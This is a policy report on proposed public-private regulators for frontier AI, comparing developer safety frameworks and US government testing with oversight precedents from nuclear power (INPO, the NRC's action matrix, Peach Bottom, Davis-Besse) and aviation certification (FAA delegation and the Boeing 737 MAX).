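# Public-private regulators for frontier AI: proposals, precedents and when the state should step in

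## Why a shared regulator is proposed for frontier AI

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Only a few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A model that drafts contracts and fixes software may also be able to help someone attack a power grid's computers or produce a pathogen. Legislators who want to regulate only frontier models define them by the computation used in training, the developer's spending or what the model can do in tests.

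In a public-private regulator, private bodies write, check or enforce the safety rules, and a public authority supervises them or holds the final power. Several older industries are regulated this way. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded standards body for AI, and three days later Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

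The case for a shared regulator is that governments have the power to regulate frontier AI but lack knowledge that developers have. Developers know what data went into a model, how they trained it and what their own safety tests found. Much of this is a trade secret, as *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) argues, and some of it is insiders' tacit knowledge. Even if developers handed over their files, governments would need people who could interpret them. Most of those people work for the developers, and government salary limits and hiring rules make them hard to recruit.

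The companies have no way to bind one another. A developer that spends extra months on safety releases its model later, loses customers and may lose the investors who would pay for the next one. Rivals could agree to slow down together, but they would risk breaking antitrust law. Only the state can hold every developer to one standard and stop a release over the developer's objection. Thomas adds that rules must change fast, since a framework written for GPT-3 would have needed substantial revision for GPT-4, and that this favours a private rule-maker. But Thomas also argues that some harms would be irreversible and too large for any company to compensate for, so the rules must be enforced before release, which requires public authority.

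Governments, however, have some knowledge that companies lack. They hold secrets about weapons and who is trying to get them, and a developer cannot fully judge a biological or nuclear risk without those secrets. The Council on Foreign Relations article also points out that tests of frontier models will soon produce national security assets, which examinations of stockbrokers have never done. A regulator staffed wholly from industry would need the state to provide information as well as to enforce its rules.

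### What the companies promise

Leading developers already publish rules for themselves. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes the common form, in which the developer commits in advance to safety measures that apply once a model crosses a specific threshold of dangerous capability.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two such thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a potentially catastrophic weapon and use it. It crosses the higher one, which concerns novel weapons, if it can replace the few world-class specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. At the lower threshold, Anthropic plans to maintain classifiers (programs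 that screen for dangerous exchanges), access controls for trusted users exempt from that screening, rewards for people who find ways around the safeguards, and security against theft of the model. The chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to proceed. They normally inform the board afterwards, and need its approval only when the argument for proceeding relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose.

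OpenAI uses two capability levels for every kind of danger. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines a "High" model as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a "Critical" model as one that could open unprecedented routes. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a High model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, and a Critical model needs safeguards while it is still in development. A group of OpenAI's own leaders recommends the safeguards.

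These promises are voluntary, and companies can soften them. In the May 2025 version of its policy, Anthropic committed to restricting deployment and further scaling if it could not show that the required safeguards were in place. The February 2026 version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and does not commit the company to following those recommendations on its own. Its stated reason is the collective action problem that Thomas describes: if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Companies can also do more than they promised. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve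 safety*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, its chief executive, wrote that keeping control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back when something looks wrong, but a voluntary policy cannot require them to do so.

Anthropic's policy does not commit the company to notify any authority when a model crosses a threshold. At the higher biological threshold, the company commits to identify the most worrying threat pathways and share advice on detecting them with policymakers, which is useful but is not a warning about a particular model. Anthropic covers its legal duties in separate documents. Such duties now include requirements in California and New York that large developers publish safety frameworks and report certain incidents. OpenAI has offered to involve the government case by case. When it set out precautions for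 its Astra model in 2026, it said it would work with "relevant government agencies" to test the model's capabilities.

### The government's testing office

In the United States, that agency is usually the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that tests frontier models. By October 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but proposals from earlier in the year, including Thomas's, use the older name.

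CAISI works by agreement with the developers. OpenAI and Anthropic have had partnerships with it since 2024, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often provide versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can measure capabilities that the safeguards would otherwise hide. Specialists from elsewhere in government can take part, and the agreements allow for testing in classified settings. The response to a bad result is what NIST calls "voluntary product improvements".

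The office is also small and unsettled. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, as ABC News reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In April 2026 one director lost the job within days of getting it, and the next resigned after a few months. The office has since stopped publishing its research, and its officials were recently asked to report informally to the White House. In June a House committee advanced a bill to give CAISI a basis in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but did not release it, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

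### Four ways to divide the work

Proposals for stronger oversight differ in who writes the rules, who checks that companies follow them, and who can force companies to comply when they don't.

| Arrangement | Who writes the rules | Who checks | Who compels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure self-regulation | Each company, or a voluntary industry body | The company and any reviewers it chooses | Nobody outside the industry |
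| Supervised self-regulatory organization (SRO) | A private body that the industry funds, subject to a public agency's approval | The SRO | The SRO, with the agency above it |
| Delegated checking | A public regulator | Private persons, often the company's own engineers, acting for the regulator | The regulator |
| Licensed verifiers | Government sets the safety goals | Private organizations with a government licence | Government, through the licence and the legal benefits that come with it |

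The companies' safety frameworks and the Frontier Model Forum are both pure self-regulation. The Forum is an industry group that coordinates risk management, and its members include every major developer except xAI. Thomas would turn it into a self-regulatory organization (SRO) by adding the statutory authority, compulsory membership and supervising agency it lacks. The usual model is FINRA, the private body that regulates US brokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission. Aviation regulators delegate part of certification to manufacturers' employees. A California bill, SB 813, would create licensed verifiers and give legal benefits to the developers they approve. Public and private roles are often mixed, as in the European Union's AI Act, a public regulation for which private bodies write many of the technical standards.

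The proposals differ most sharply on how involved companies should be in writing standards. Thomas criticizes the California bill for giving them no direct role, arguing that its standard-setters would then know as little as any ordinary agency does. The Council on Foreign Relations article takes nearly the opposite view. It would let industry pay for shared testing tools but not for the process that defines what "safe" means.

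The underlying fear is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates instead of the public. This can happen without corruption, because a regulator that depends on firms for information, staff and fees can come to see problems as they do. The Council on Foreign Relations article cites the credit-rating agencies, whose income came from the issuers they rated and whose public standing suffered badly in the 2008 crisis. Thomas accepts the danger but replies that every scheme faces it, including the present one, in which companies lobby out of public view. The proposed remedies are independent directors, whistleblower protection and an agency willing to intervene. These would face a hard task, because a self-regulatory organization for frontier AI might have a dozen members, each with a board seat, and could hardly function without the cooperation of the largest two or three.

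Moving the work into government does not remove the problem. Critics of CAISI's new ties to the White House worry that officials could alter or mute its findings in deference to the technology industry.

### From a finding to an order

Whatever the arrangement, it will sooner or later have to deal with a developer that finds something wrong with its own model. Escalation is the passage of such a finding from the company to an outside body and from there to state action, by steps of rising force. What happens between the company's discovery and a state order to act? The answer depends on five things, and they can be asked of a nuclear plant or a bank as well as of an AI company:

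1. What is the trigger, meaning the event, measurement or finding that sets off the next step?
2. Who must report it, and to whom?
3. Who decides what to do?
4. What may they order?
5. What is the default, meaning what happens if nobody decides?

The default determines the outcome whenever the people in charge are unsure, short of staff or under pressure. Anthropic's 2025 policy had a cautious default, under which the company would treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was sufficiently far below it.

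A hypothetical case illustrates the questions. A developer has finished training a model, its staff already use it internally, and the public release is three weeks away. In a test with the safeguards switched off, volunteers with undergraduate biology degrees plan how to produce and release a known pathogen. Those with the model's help do far better than those with only the internet, and the result exceeds the company's own threshold. The result is uncertain because the groups were small and the volunteers only wrote plans and did no laboratory work. New safeguards are ready, but nobody has spent long trying to break them. A competitor expects to release a comparable model in the same month.

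The developer knows the most because it has the full transcripts, knows how hard its testers pushed, and can judge how soon better safeguards might be ready. It can repeat the test, limit the model to vetted users, postpone the release or go ahead. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the safety officer would make that choice. At OpenAI, the model would probably count as High, and the company would hold it back until it judged the risk small enough. Neither company would know whether the competitor had found the same thing, and neither could make it wait.

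An outside tester can learn only what the developer lets it see. Private firms have relevant skills. In October 2026, for example, Scale published a benchmark for chemistry risks through a partnership with CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Such a firm could repeat the biological test, say whether the result holds up and compare the model with others it has examined. But developers grant access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under a non-disclosure agreement, as the Council on Foreign Relations article notes. The tester could urge a delay but not impose one, and a public warning might breach its contract. Anthropic lets its external reviewers publish their criticisms, but not confidential or national security information, which would include much of the detail here. The biological finding alone would not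 oblige Anthropic to commission such a review. Anthropic must do so when a heavily redacted risk report covers a model that has crossed a separate threshold, for automating AI research, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body in the company's governance, asks for one.

CAISI might know nothing unless the developer had brought it the model or told it about the result. If it had the model, CAISI could test it without safeguards in a classified setting, call in weapons specialists and compare the result with what it had seen from other developers. It would be better placed than anyone else to notice that two companies had the same problem. It could then advise the developer to wait, but its agreements rely on voluntary improvements. Other parts of the state have powers to compel, but somebody would have to bring them the finding, persuade them it was sound and identify a law that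 applied. The model would go on sale in three weeks unless the developer chose to wait.

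## Nuclear power: an industry body working beside a state regulator

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water drained out of the reactor. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. Eighteen months earlier a similar valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer. Operators there had made the same mistake but noticed it in time, and nobody passed a clear warning to Three Mile Island. A presidential commission under John Kemeny concluded in October 1979 that the basic problems were with people and organizations more than equipment. It urged the industry to set its own safety standards and have an independent body check that each company met them.

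The utilities that owned nuclear plants were already creating such a body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). They paid for it and filled its board, but they also gave it the authority to press any one of them to change, an arrangement that the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* calls unusual. (The NRC is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses reactors.)

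Each company had reason to want the others watched. A second accident anywhere could have turned the public and Congress against every reactor in the country, including the well-run ones. Joseph Rees's 1994 book on INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, takes its title from this predicament. The companies were also tied financially by the Price-Anderson Act, the federal law on nuclear liability. When a reactor has an accident, its owner's private insurance pays first. If the damage exceeds that cover, all the other reactor owners must contribute, up to a fixed amount per reactor. The commentator Devanney calls this a "suicide pact" and argues that Three Mile Island made the utilities notice that they were one another's insurers.

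The law doesn't require US utilities to join INPO, but every utility with a nuclear plant belongs, according to *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026). Insurers consult INPO's practices when deciding whether to cover a reactor and what to charge, and Devanney thinks a plant outside INPO could hardly get insurance.

### How INPO evaluates a plant

INPO keeps its evaluations confidential. A detailed record of its evaluations of Peach Bottom, a two-reactor plant in Pennsylvania, became public because Austin (1988), the president of Philadelphia Electric, sent the NRC a letter from INPO's president, Zack Pate, with INPO papers attached. These documents show how the process worked in the 1980s.

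A team that includes experienced staff from other utilities visits the plant and compares what it sees with written performance objectives. At Peach Bottom in December 1985, for example, one objective was that managers should monitor and improve all aspects of the plant's operation. The evaluators found that managers took too little part in day-to-day supervision and recommended that they spend more time watching the work themselves.

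INPO then presents the results to the utility's top executives at an exit meeting. Before the January 1986 meeting, Pate sent the chief executive extracts from the team's notes, with recurring problems marked in the margin, and asked for a private conversation afterwards. INPO also gives the plant an overall rating, and on the scale it used then, 5 was the lowest category. According to Rees, INPO's president showed the ratings to all the chief executives together at an annual conference, so the head of a badly run utility had to face colleagues who would share the cost of an accident.

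A plant's numerical rating also helps determine its insurance costs, INPO's chief executive told the commission investigating the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. The utilities jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which covers damage to their plants. As a condition of cover, Philadelphia Electric had to instruct INPO to send NEIL every evaluation report.

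If a plant does badly, INPO brings the next evaluation forward and sends a small team to check progress in between. Its president writes to the chief executive and may visit. If the chief executive does not respond, INPO can go to the utility's board. In its first 15 years, INPO had no legal power to order shutdowns, but it persuaded some companies to shut down plants, or to delay starting them, until they had fixed particular problems.

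INPO now also monitors plants continuously, using data on equipment, power output and events. When staff see a large enough gap in performance, they write it up as an "area for improvement", an INPO executive explained in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026).

US reactors ran about 60 percent of the time in the year after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident and more than 90 percent by the late 2000s, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). It is hard to say how much of this improvement is due to INPO. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), published by the industry's lobby, the Nuclear Energy Institute, credits the utilities' safety culture and the NRC as well as INPO. Running time is also an imperfect measure of safety, since a plant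 can run for years with a dangerous undetected fault.

### The NRC's ladder of responses

The NRC has the legal power that INPO lacks. Since 2000 it has used the Reactor Oversight Process to decide how strongly to intervene at each plant. Its inspectors write findings, and the companies submit data on performance indicators every quarter. The NRC gives each finding and indicator a color according to its importance for safety: Green for very low, White for low, Yellow for moderate and Red for high. It then uses the colors to place the plant in one of the five columns of a table called the action matrix. The version below comes from the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026), revised in May 2026.

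| Column | What puts a plant there | What the company must do | What the NRC does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Licensee response | Everything is Green, apart from any White findings that the company identified itself | Correct problems through its own program | Carries out its normal inspections |
| 2. Regulatory response | Other White results | Find the causes and correct them | Adds an inspection and discusses the problem with the company |
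| 3. Degraded performance | One Yellow result | Also examine whether its safety culture contributed | Carries out a broader inspection; the regional head or a deputy meets senior managers |
| 4. Multiple or repetitive degraded cornerstone | Two or more Yellow results, or one Red | Write an improvement plan, commission an outside review of its safety culture and meet the commissioners, normally within six months | Inspects in depth and puts the company's commitments in a formal letter; may issue orders, including a shutdown |
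| 5. Unacceptable performance | The NRC lacks reasonable assurance that the company can or will protect the public | Stop operating, commission the outside review and meet the commissioners about what must happen before restart | Orders a shutdown |

A plant that has moved to a higher column stays there until it passes the additional inspection, even if its numbers improve. To leave Column 4, it must also carry out the commitments in the letter. A company can appeal a color, but the finding counts while the NRC considers the appeal. NRC staff who want to depart from the prescribed response need approval from the agency's top official, who must inform the commissioners.

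The colors determine the steps up to Column 4 almost mechanically, but a shutdown depends on officials' judgment. An order is optional in Column 4, and no number of Red findings automatically puts a plant in Column 5. Officials have to judge that they have lost confidence in the company. By contrast, when a bank's capital falls below certain levels, its regulator has duties it cannot simply decline. The NRC can also skip steps, because the matrix does not limit its powers under the Atomic Energy Act.

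Since the May 2026 revision, a White finding no longer moves a plant out of Column 1 if the company identified the problem, although the NRC still reviews the company's analysis of the cause. This encourages companies to look for faults and report them, but the NRC also does less when they find one.

Critics have complained that plants can stay on the ladder's middle rungs for years. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2011), an advocacy group, calculated that nearly 20 percent of reactors had spent at least 40 percent of the system's first decade in what it called the NRC's "penalty box". It argued that an effective system would detect decline sooner and get plants back to normal faster.

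### Peach Bottom, 1987

On 31 March 1987, before the action matrix existed, the NRC ordered Peach Bottom to shut down because its operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had known for more than two years that the plant was badly run.

INPO's evaluators found clear signs of decline at Peach Bottom in December 1984 and told the chief executive. A year later they gave the plant the lowest rating, 5, and Pate wrote that its standards were "unacceptably low". The executives were defensive at the exit meeting, so INPO sent a special letter. In April 1986 INPO checked on progress, and Pate met privately with the chief executive and the chief operating officer to discuss, among other things, a recent error with the reactor's control rods. Operators at other plants had made similar errors, but nobody had trained Peach Bottom's operators to learn from them. Much the same failure had preceded the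 Three Mile Island accident. In October 1986 INPO found some improvement and raised the rating to 4.

The NRC had been giving similar warnings. In June 1986 it fined the company $200,000 for a series of operator errors that it said showed a "generally complacent attitude". The NRC's top staff official wrote to the company's chief executive, and the NRC's chairman met him privately that November. The company reorganized its management and made plans, and the plant kept running.

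Six General Electric engineers reported the sleeping, which neither body's inspectors had discovered. The company had hired them in late 1986 to work alongside the operators and make them more professional. They told the company's managers what they saw and, when nothing changed, told the NRC. According to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987), a regional office received the information on 24 March. Within a week, investigators had confirmed enough of it for the agency to issue the order, which gave the company 36 hours to shut down the one reactor still running. The legal ground was that the agency "no longer had reasonable assurance" that the company would run the plant safely, according to the NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988). The agency therefore did not have to prove that an accident was likely.

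INPO's most forceful intervention came after the shutdown. In August 1987 Pate told a committee of the company's board that the recovery plan might satisfy the NRC but would not fix the underlying problem, the company's leadership. The executives disputed this and at first refused to let INPO see their interviews with staff. Pate insisted, and in December INPO learned that at least one witness had reported that everyone in the control room was asleep at the same time. In January 1988 Pate sent the board the letter that Austin later passed on. In it, Pate pointed out that operators had lost their jobs while nobody at headquarters seemed to have been held to account. The chief executive and Austin both left their posts that year.

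Pate's letter also shows that INPO's findings went to the company and, by standing instruction, to its insurer. His chronology mentions no warning from INPO to the NRC before the shutdown, and no action by the insurer. Pate did not ask the company to show the NRC INPO's findings until January 1988. The NRC happened to have reached similar conclusions by itself, but the system did not ensure that it would.

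The order meant that the plant, which would otherwise have kept running, had to stay shut until the NRC agreed to a restart in 1989. The shutdown cost the company about $250 million, including its share of a $1.25 million fine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. The fine was the largest in the NRC's history but a tiny part of the total. INPO had repeatedly warned the executives without effect while the plant was earning money, but it had much more influence once the company had to satisfy the NRC to reopen. Rees likewise argues that INPO's power over its members depends on the government regulator behind it.

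### Davis-Besse, 2002

In March 2002 workers repairing the reactor at Davis-Besse found a hole in the lid of its pressure vessel. Boric acid from the cooling water had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless-steel lining, not designed to do so, was holding back the pressure. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water rapidly.

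INPO's evaluators and the NRC's inspectors had both missed the corrosion, although the acid had been leaving visible deposits for years. The NRC regarded Davis-Besse as a good performer, so it had no reason under the action matrix to inspect the plant more closely. The agency issued a Red finding in 2003, after the plant had been shut for a year. The two organizations were not independent safeguards, because both placed too much trust in a company that had failed to investigate its own leak.

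The NRC also had a chance to find the hole earlier. In August 2001, after other plants had discovered cracked nozzles, it asked the most vulnerable plants to inspect theirs by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, wanted to wait for its next refueling in the spring. NRC staff drafted a shutdown order but then accepted a compromise that let the plant run until mid-February. The agency's inspector general later concluded that a desire to spare the company the cost of an early shutdown had strongly influenced the decision. The inspector general also found that the staff had in effect demanded proof of a safety problem, when the legal question was whether they still had reasonable assurance of safety. The NRC had applied that standard within a week at Peach Bottom, where it had witnesses, but at Davis-Besse the evidence was a statistical risk, and the NRC gave the company the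 benefit of the doubt.

Both bodies responded by paying more attention to how companies treat safety. INPO published its *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture* (2004), and the NRC revised its assessment manual in 2004 and 2006 to use independent assessments and cover safety culture more fully. A frontier AI developer could present the same problem if it stopped looking for a danger that its early tests had hinted at, and a ladder of escalating responses that starts with a finding would not be triggered until somebody made one.

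### A mutual insurer for AI developers

*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Kvist, September 2026) proposes that frontier AI companies form a mutual insurer, an insurer owned by its customers. The developers would pay into a common fund and bear one another's losses. With their own money at stake, they would have reason to make the insurer enforce safety standards, arrange peer review of incidents and fund shared safety research. The paper argues that ordinary lawsuits cannot do this, because courts are slow and most cases end in settlements drafted by lawyers, with no expert investigation of what went wrong.

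The economic argument is that an insurer of many companies gains from safety measures that no single company would pay for. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) compares this with fire insurance. A homeowner who makes a house fire-resistant also protects the neighbors but gets nothing for protecting them, while an insurer that covers the whole street saves money on every house. Insurance could also help with damage too large for a developer to pay for. A developer has less incentive to be careful about such damage because it would go bankrupt before covering the full cost.

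Trout (2025) does not expect the market to produce such an insurer unaided, and suggests a legal mandate to carry insurance that would cover only catastrophic risks and encourage a specialized insurer or mutual to form. The mandate would bar pure captives, which are insurers owned by the company they insure, because a developer could otherwise satisfy the law by insuring itself.

Kvist and Dattani have a commercial interest in AI insurance as co-founders of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup that sells insurance and safety certification for AI agents and raised $15 million in seed funding (Fortune, 2025). A mandate would probably increase demand for the kind of expertise the company sells. Trout is a research fellow there, but says that the company did not fund the research behind the 2026 article and that the research was complete before the fellowship began. Others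 without that connection have suggested similar arrangements. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, from the research organization GovAI, lists a developers' mutual among several possible ways to cover catastrophic AI risk, alongside government backstops.

The nuclear comparison is weakest on competition. In 1979 most US utilities were monopolies in their own territories, so a utility could let another's engineers inspect its plant without risking the loss of customers to them. AI developers compete for the same customers and often the same staff. A reviewer from a rival company would see unreleased models and the methods behind them, and the rival might gain from delaying a release. The insurer could hire its own reviewers instead, but it would have to recruit from the same small pool of experts as everyone else.

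An article on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) replies that AI companies would want to monitor their rivals and cooperate on safety if each had to help pay for the others' disasters. Many of the largest US law firms belong to mutual insurers even though they compete fiercely. But AI companies could give away more by sharing safety information than law firms do by explaining how they avoid malpractice, because the results of a dangerous-capability test can reveal what a new model can do.

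INPO is now finding it harder to recruit reactor startups, which resemble AI developers. Camacho reported in April 2026 that several had balked at joining, and that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot program for new reactors belonged to INPO's program for suppliers. An adviser to one company said it was too early to commit. INPO says it has confidentiality agreements or early talks with a dozen more companies, and some startups may join once they need insurance for a working reactor. The NRC's chairman has cited the industry's strong safety culture to justify fewer inspections, but that argument will not apply to newcomers that stay outside INPO.

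A mutual would also have to remain solvent after its first large claim. Nuclear operators spread the cost of an accident across dozens of reactors, but there are only a few frontier developers, and the same flaw could affect several of their models at once. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler 2025) therefore proposes three layers: compulsory private insurance for each developer, an industry pool for recurring, non-catastrophic losses, and federal reinsurance for the worst events. Price-Anderson similarly limits the industry's burden by capping what the nuclear industry must pay.

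The insurer could raise a developer's premiums, attach conditions to its cover or refuse to renew it, but a rich developer could go without insurance unless the law required it. If the law did require it and a public authority enforced the rule, losing cover could stop a developer from operating.

In the hypothetical case of the biological test three weeks before a release, there is no incident to review yet. The mutual would need a right to see such results before any harm occurs, as INPO sees how a plant runs before anything breaks. It could then refuse cover unless the developer delayed the release. But its board would consist of the developer's competitors or people they had chosen. Unless the law required the mutual to notify the government, the finding could stop with the insurer, as INPO's reports on Peach Bottom did.

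## Aviation: manufacturers certifying aircraft for the state

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve every airliner design, but engineers employed by the manufacturer make many of the findings behind that approval. Because these engineers act for the FAA, any fault they notice should in principle reach the agency at once, but several that they noticed on the Boeing 737 MAX did not.

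### How the FAA certifies an aircraft

An airliner needs three approvals. A type certificate covers the design, a production certificate covers the factory, and an airworthiness certificate covers each finished plane.

To get a type certificate, the manufacturer first agrees with the FAA on which regulations apply and how it will show that the design meets each one. It then carries out the analyses, laboratory tests and test flights, and somebody has to judge whether the evidence for each requirement is good enough. The target for failures that would destroy the plane is about one per billion flight hours. Engineers can't measure such a low rate by testing, so they calculate it, partly from assumptions about how pilots will react. A new version of an old plane gets an amended certificate, and the review concentrates on what has changed. The FAA certified the first 737 MAX this way on 8 March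 2017, fifty years after the original 737.

The FAA also approves factories in stages. *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026) reports that the FAA recently added the 737 to the production certificate for Boeing's complex in Everett, Washington, but that Boeing still had to complete an FAA audit before delivering any 737s from the new line there.

An airline cannot carry passengers in a plane until the FAA has approved the plane's design. After approval, the plane can keep flying unless the FAA intervenes. The FAA can issue an airworthiness directive, which legally requires operators to inspect the plane, repair it or change how they fly it. It can also ground a whole fleet by emergency order.

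Congress has allowed the FAA and its predecessor to delegate certification findings to private persons since the 1950s. A new airliner requires thousands of findings, and the people who best understand its newest systems usually work for the company that designed them. Dan Elwell, then the FAA's acting head, told senators in March 2019 that the agency would need roughly 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion to do all the work itself.

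The FAA used to appoint individual engineers inside companies and deal with them directly. Under Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which it created in 2005 and extended to Boeing in 2009, it authorizes the company itself. The company chooses and pays the members of its ODA unit. The FAA (2026) describes Boeing's unit as "an independent group within the company that represents the FAA". The FAA still writes the rules and issues the type certificate. It decides which findings to delegate and can take any of them back. It can also issue directives and ground planes.

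The careers of the unit's members therefore depend on the company they are checking, and private verifiers paid by AI developers have a similar problem. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Transportation Committee, 2020) cites an internal Boeing survey from 2016 in which 39 percent of the members who responded said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about what would happen if they reported it. The report draws on about 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others.

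### What Boeing knew, and what the FAA heard

The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted in a different position, which made the plane less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor showed the nose pointing too high relative to the airflow, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to push the nose down, without a command from the pilots. The plane had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly in normal flight.

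Boeing wanted airlines to be able to move pilots from the older 737 to the MAX without simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines, which had 200 firm orders, a discount of at least $1 million per plane if the FAA required such training. Drawing attention to a new system that moved the tail automatically would have put that goal at risk.

The House committee reconstructed what people inside Boeing knew and whether they told the FAA.

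| When | What people at Boeing knew | What reached the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2012 | In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and called the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes four seconds | The committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA, although at least four ODA unit members knew |
| June 2013 | Staff planned to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and training | An ODA unit member agreed to the plan. The committee has no evidence that the member told the FAA |
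| March 2016 | Boeing gave MCAS more power to move the tail at low speed. Hours later, it asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual | The officials who agreed to the removal learned of the redesign only after the first crash |
| June 2016 | After a test flight, an ODA unit member raised concerns about faulty sensor readings and repeated activation. Colleagues discounted them | The member did not tell the FAA |
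| August 2017 | Boeing found that an alert meant to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed did not work on most MAX planes | An ODA unit member agreed to delay the repair until 2020. The FAA learned of the fault after the first crash |

Democratic staff wrote the House report, and Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But the table rests largely on Boeing's own emails and engineering documents, and other investigators also found serious weaknesses. The Transportation Department's inspector general concluded in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA was left with a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS, according to AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues*. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee, then chaired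 by a Republican, found that Boeing had improperly influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilots' reactions even during the recertification after the crashes.

Boeing had no legal duty to pass on the 2012 simulator result, and the House committee concedes that some of the unit members' failures to report information broke no FAA rules. This makes the case more troubling for anyone who wants to copy delegation. The unit members' task was to check whether the design complied with the regulations, and nobody had clearly told them to report anything that would have changed the FAA's view of the plane.

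### From the first crash to the grounding

On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, recognized the problem and told the crew to cut the electrical power to the stabilizer. The captain logged the warnings the crew had seen but not the step that had saved the plane. The next day a different crew took off in the same aircraft as Lion Air flight 610. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

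On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive reminding pilots how to stop the stabilizer from moving on its own. The FAA had deleted a reference to MCAS from its draft. Boeing explained the system to airlines three days later, after they asked about it.

In early December FAA engineers estimated the risk of leaving the software as it was. They put the fleet at 4,800 planes and its life at 30 years. Even assuming that 99 out of 100 pilots would respond correctly, they projected more than 15 further fatal crashes over that time, with more than 2,900 deaths. An FAA review board considered the estimate on 11 December. The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software, which it expected to be ready by July 2019.

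Rough arithmetic helps explain how a regulator could accept such a projection. Fifteen crashes among 4,800 planes over 30 years is one crash per 9,600 plane-years. About 350 MAX planes would be in service over the seven months before the repair, or about 200 plane-years. On those figures, the chance of another crash before July was about 2 percent.

When the first crash happened, airlines had been flying the MAX for 17 months and had fewer than 240 of them, so the fleet had flown at most 340 plane-years. One crash in that time is at least 28 times the rate implied by the FAA's estimate. One accident is weak evidence of a crash rate, and pilots who had read the directive might well do better than the Lion Air crew. But the estimate depended heavily on the assumption about pilots, and Boeing had a test result that cast doubt on that assumption.

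The estimate also seems to have had little effect inside the FAA. Ali Bahrami, its head of safety, told the House committee a year later that he did not know the estimate's details. The FAA would not tell the committee which senior officials had seen it. Bahrami defended the decision to keep the plane flying by saying that pilots are part of the system and that the FAA relies on them to do certain things. On 17 December Boeing told the FAA that it had not reassessed the possible failures of MCAS after the 2016 redesign, but insisted that it had broken no rules. A draft FAA review in February 2019 also found no violations. That month FAA officials described the Lion Air crash to the committee's leaders as a "one-off". Boeing delivered nearly 150 more MAX planes between the two accidents.

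Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa. A faulty sensor had again triggered MCAS. All 157 people on board died, bringing the total for the two flights to 346.

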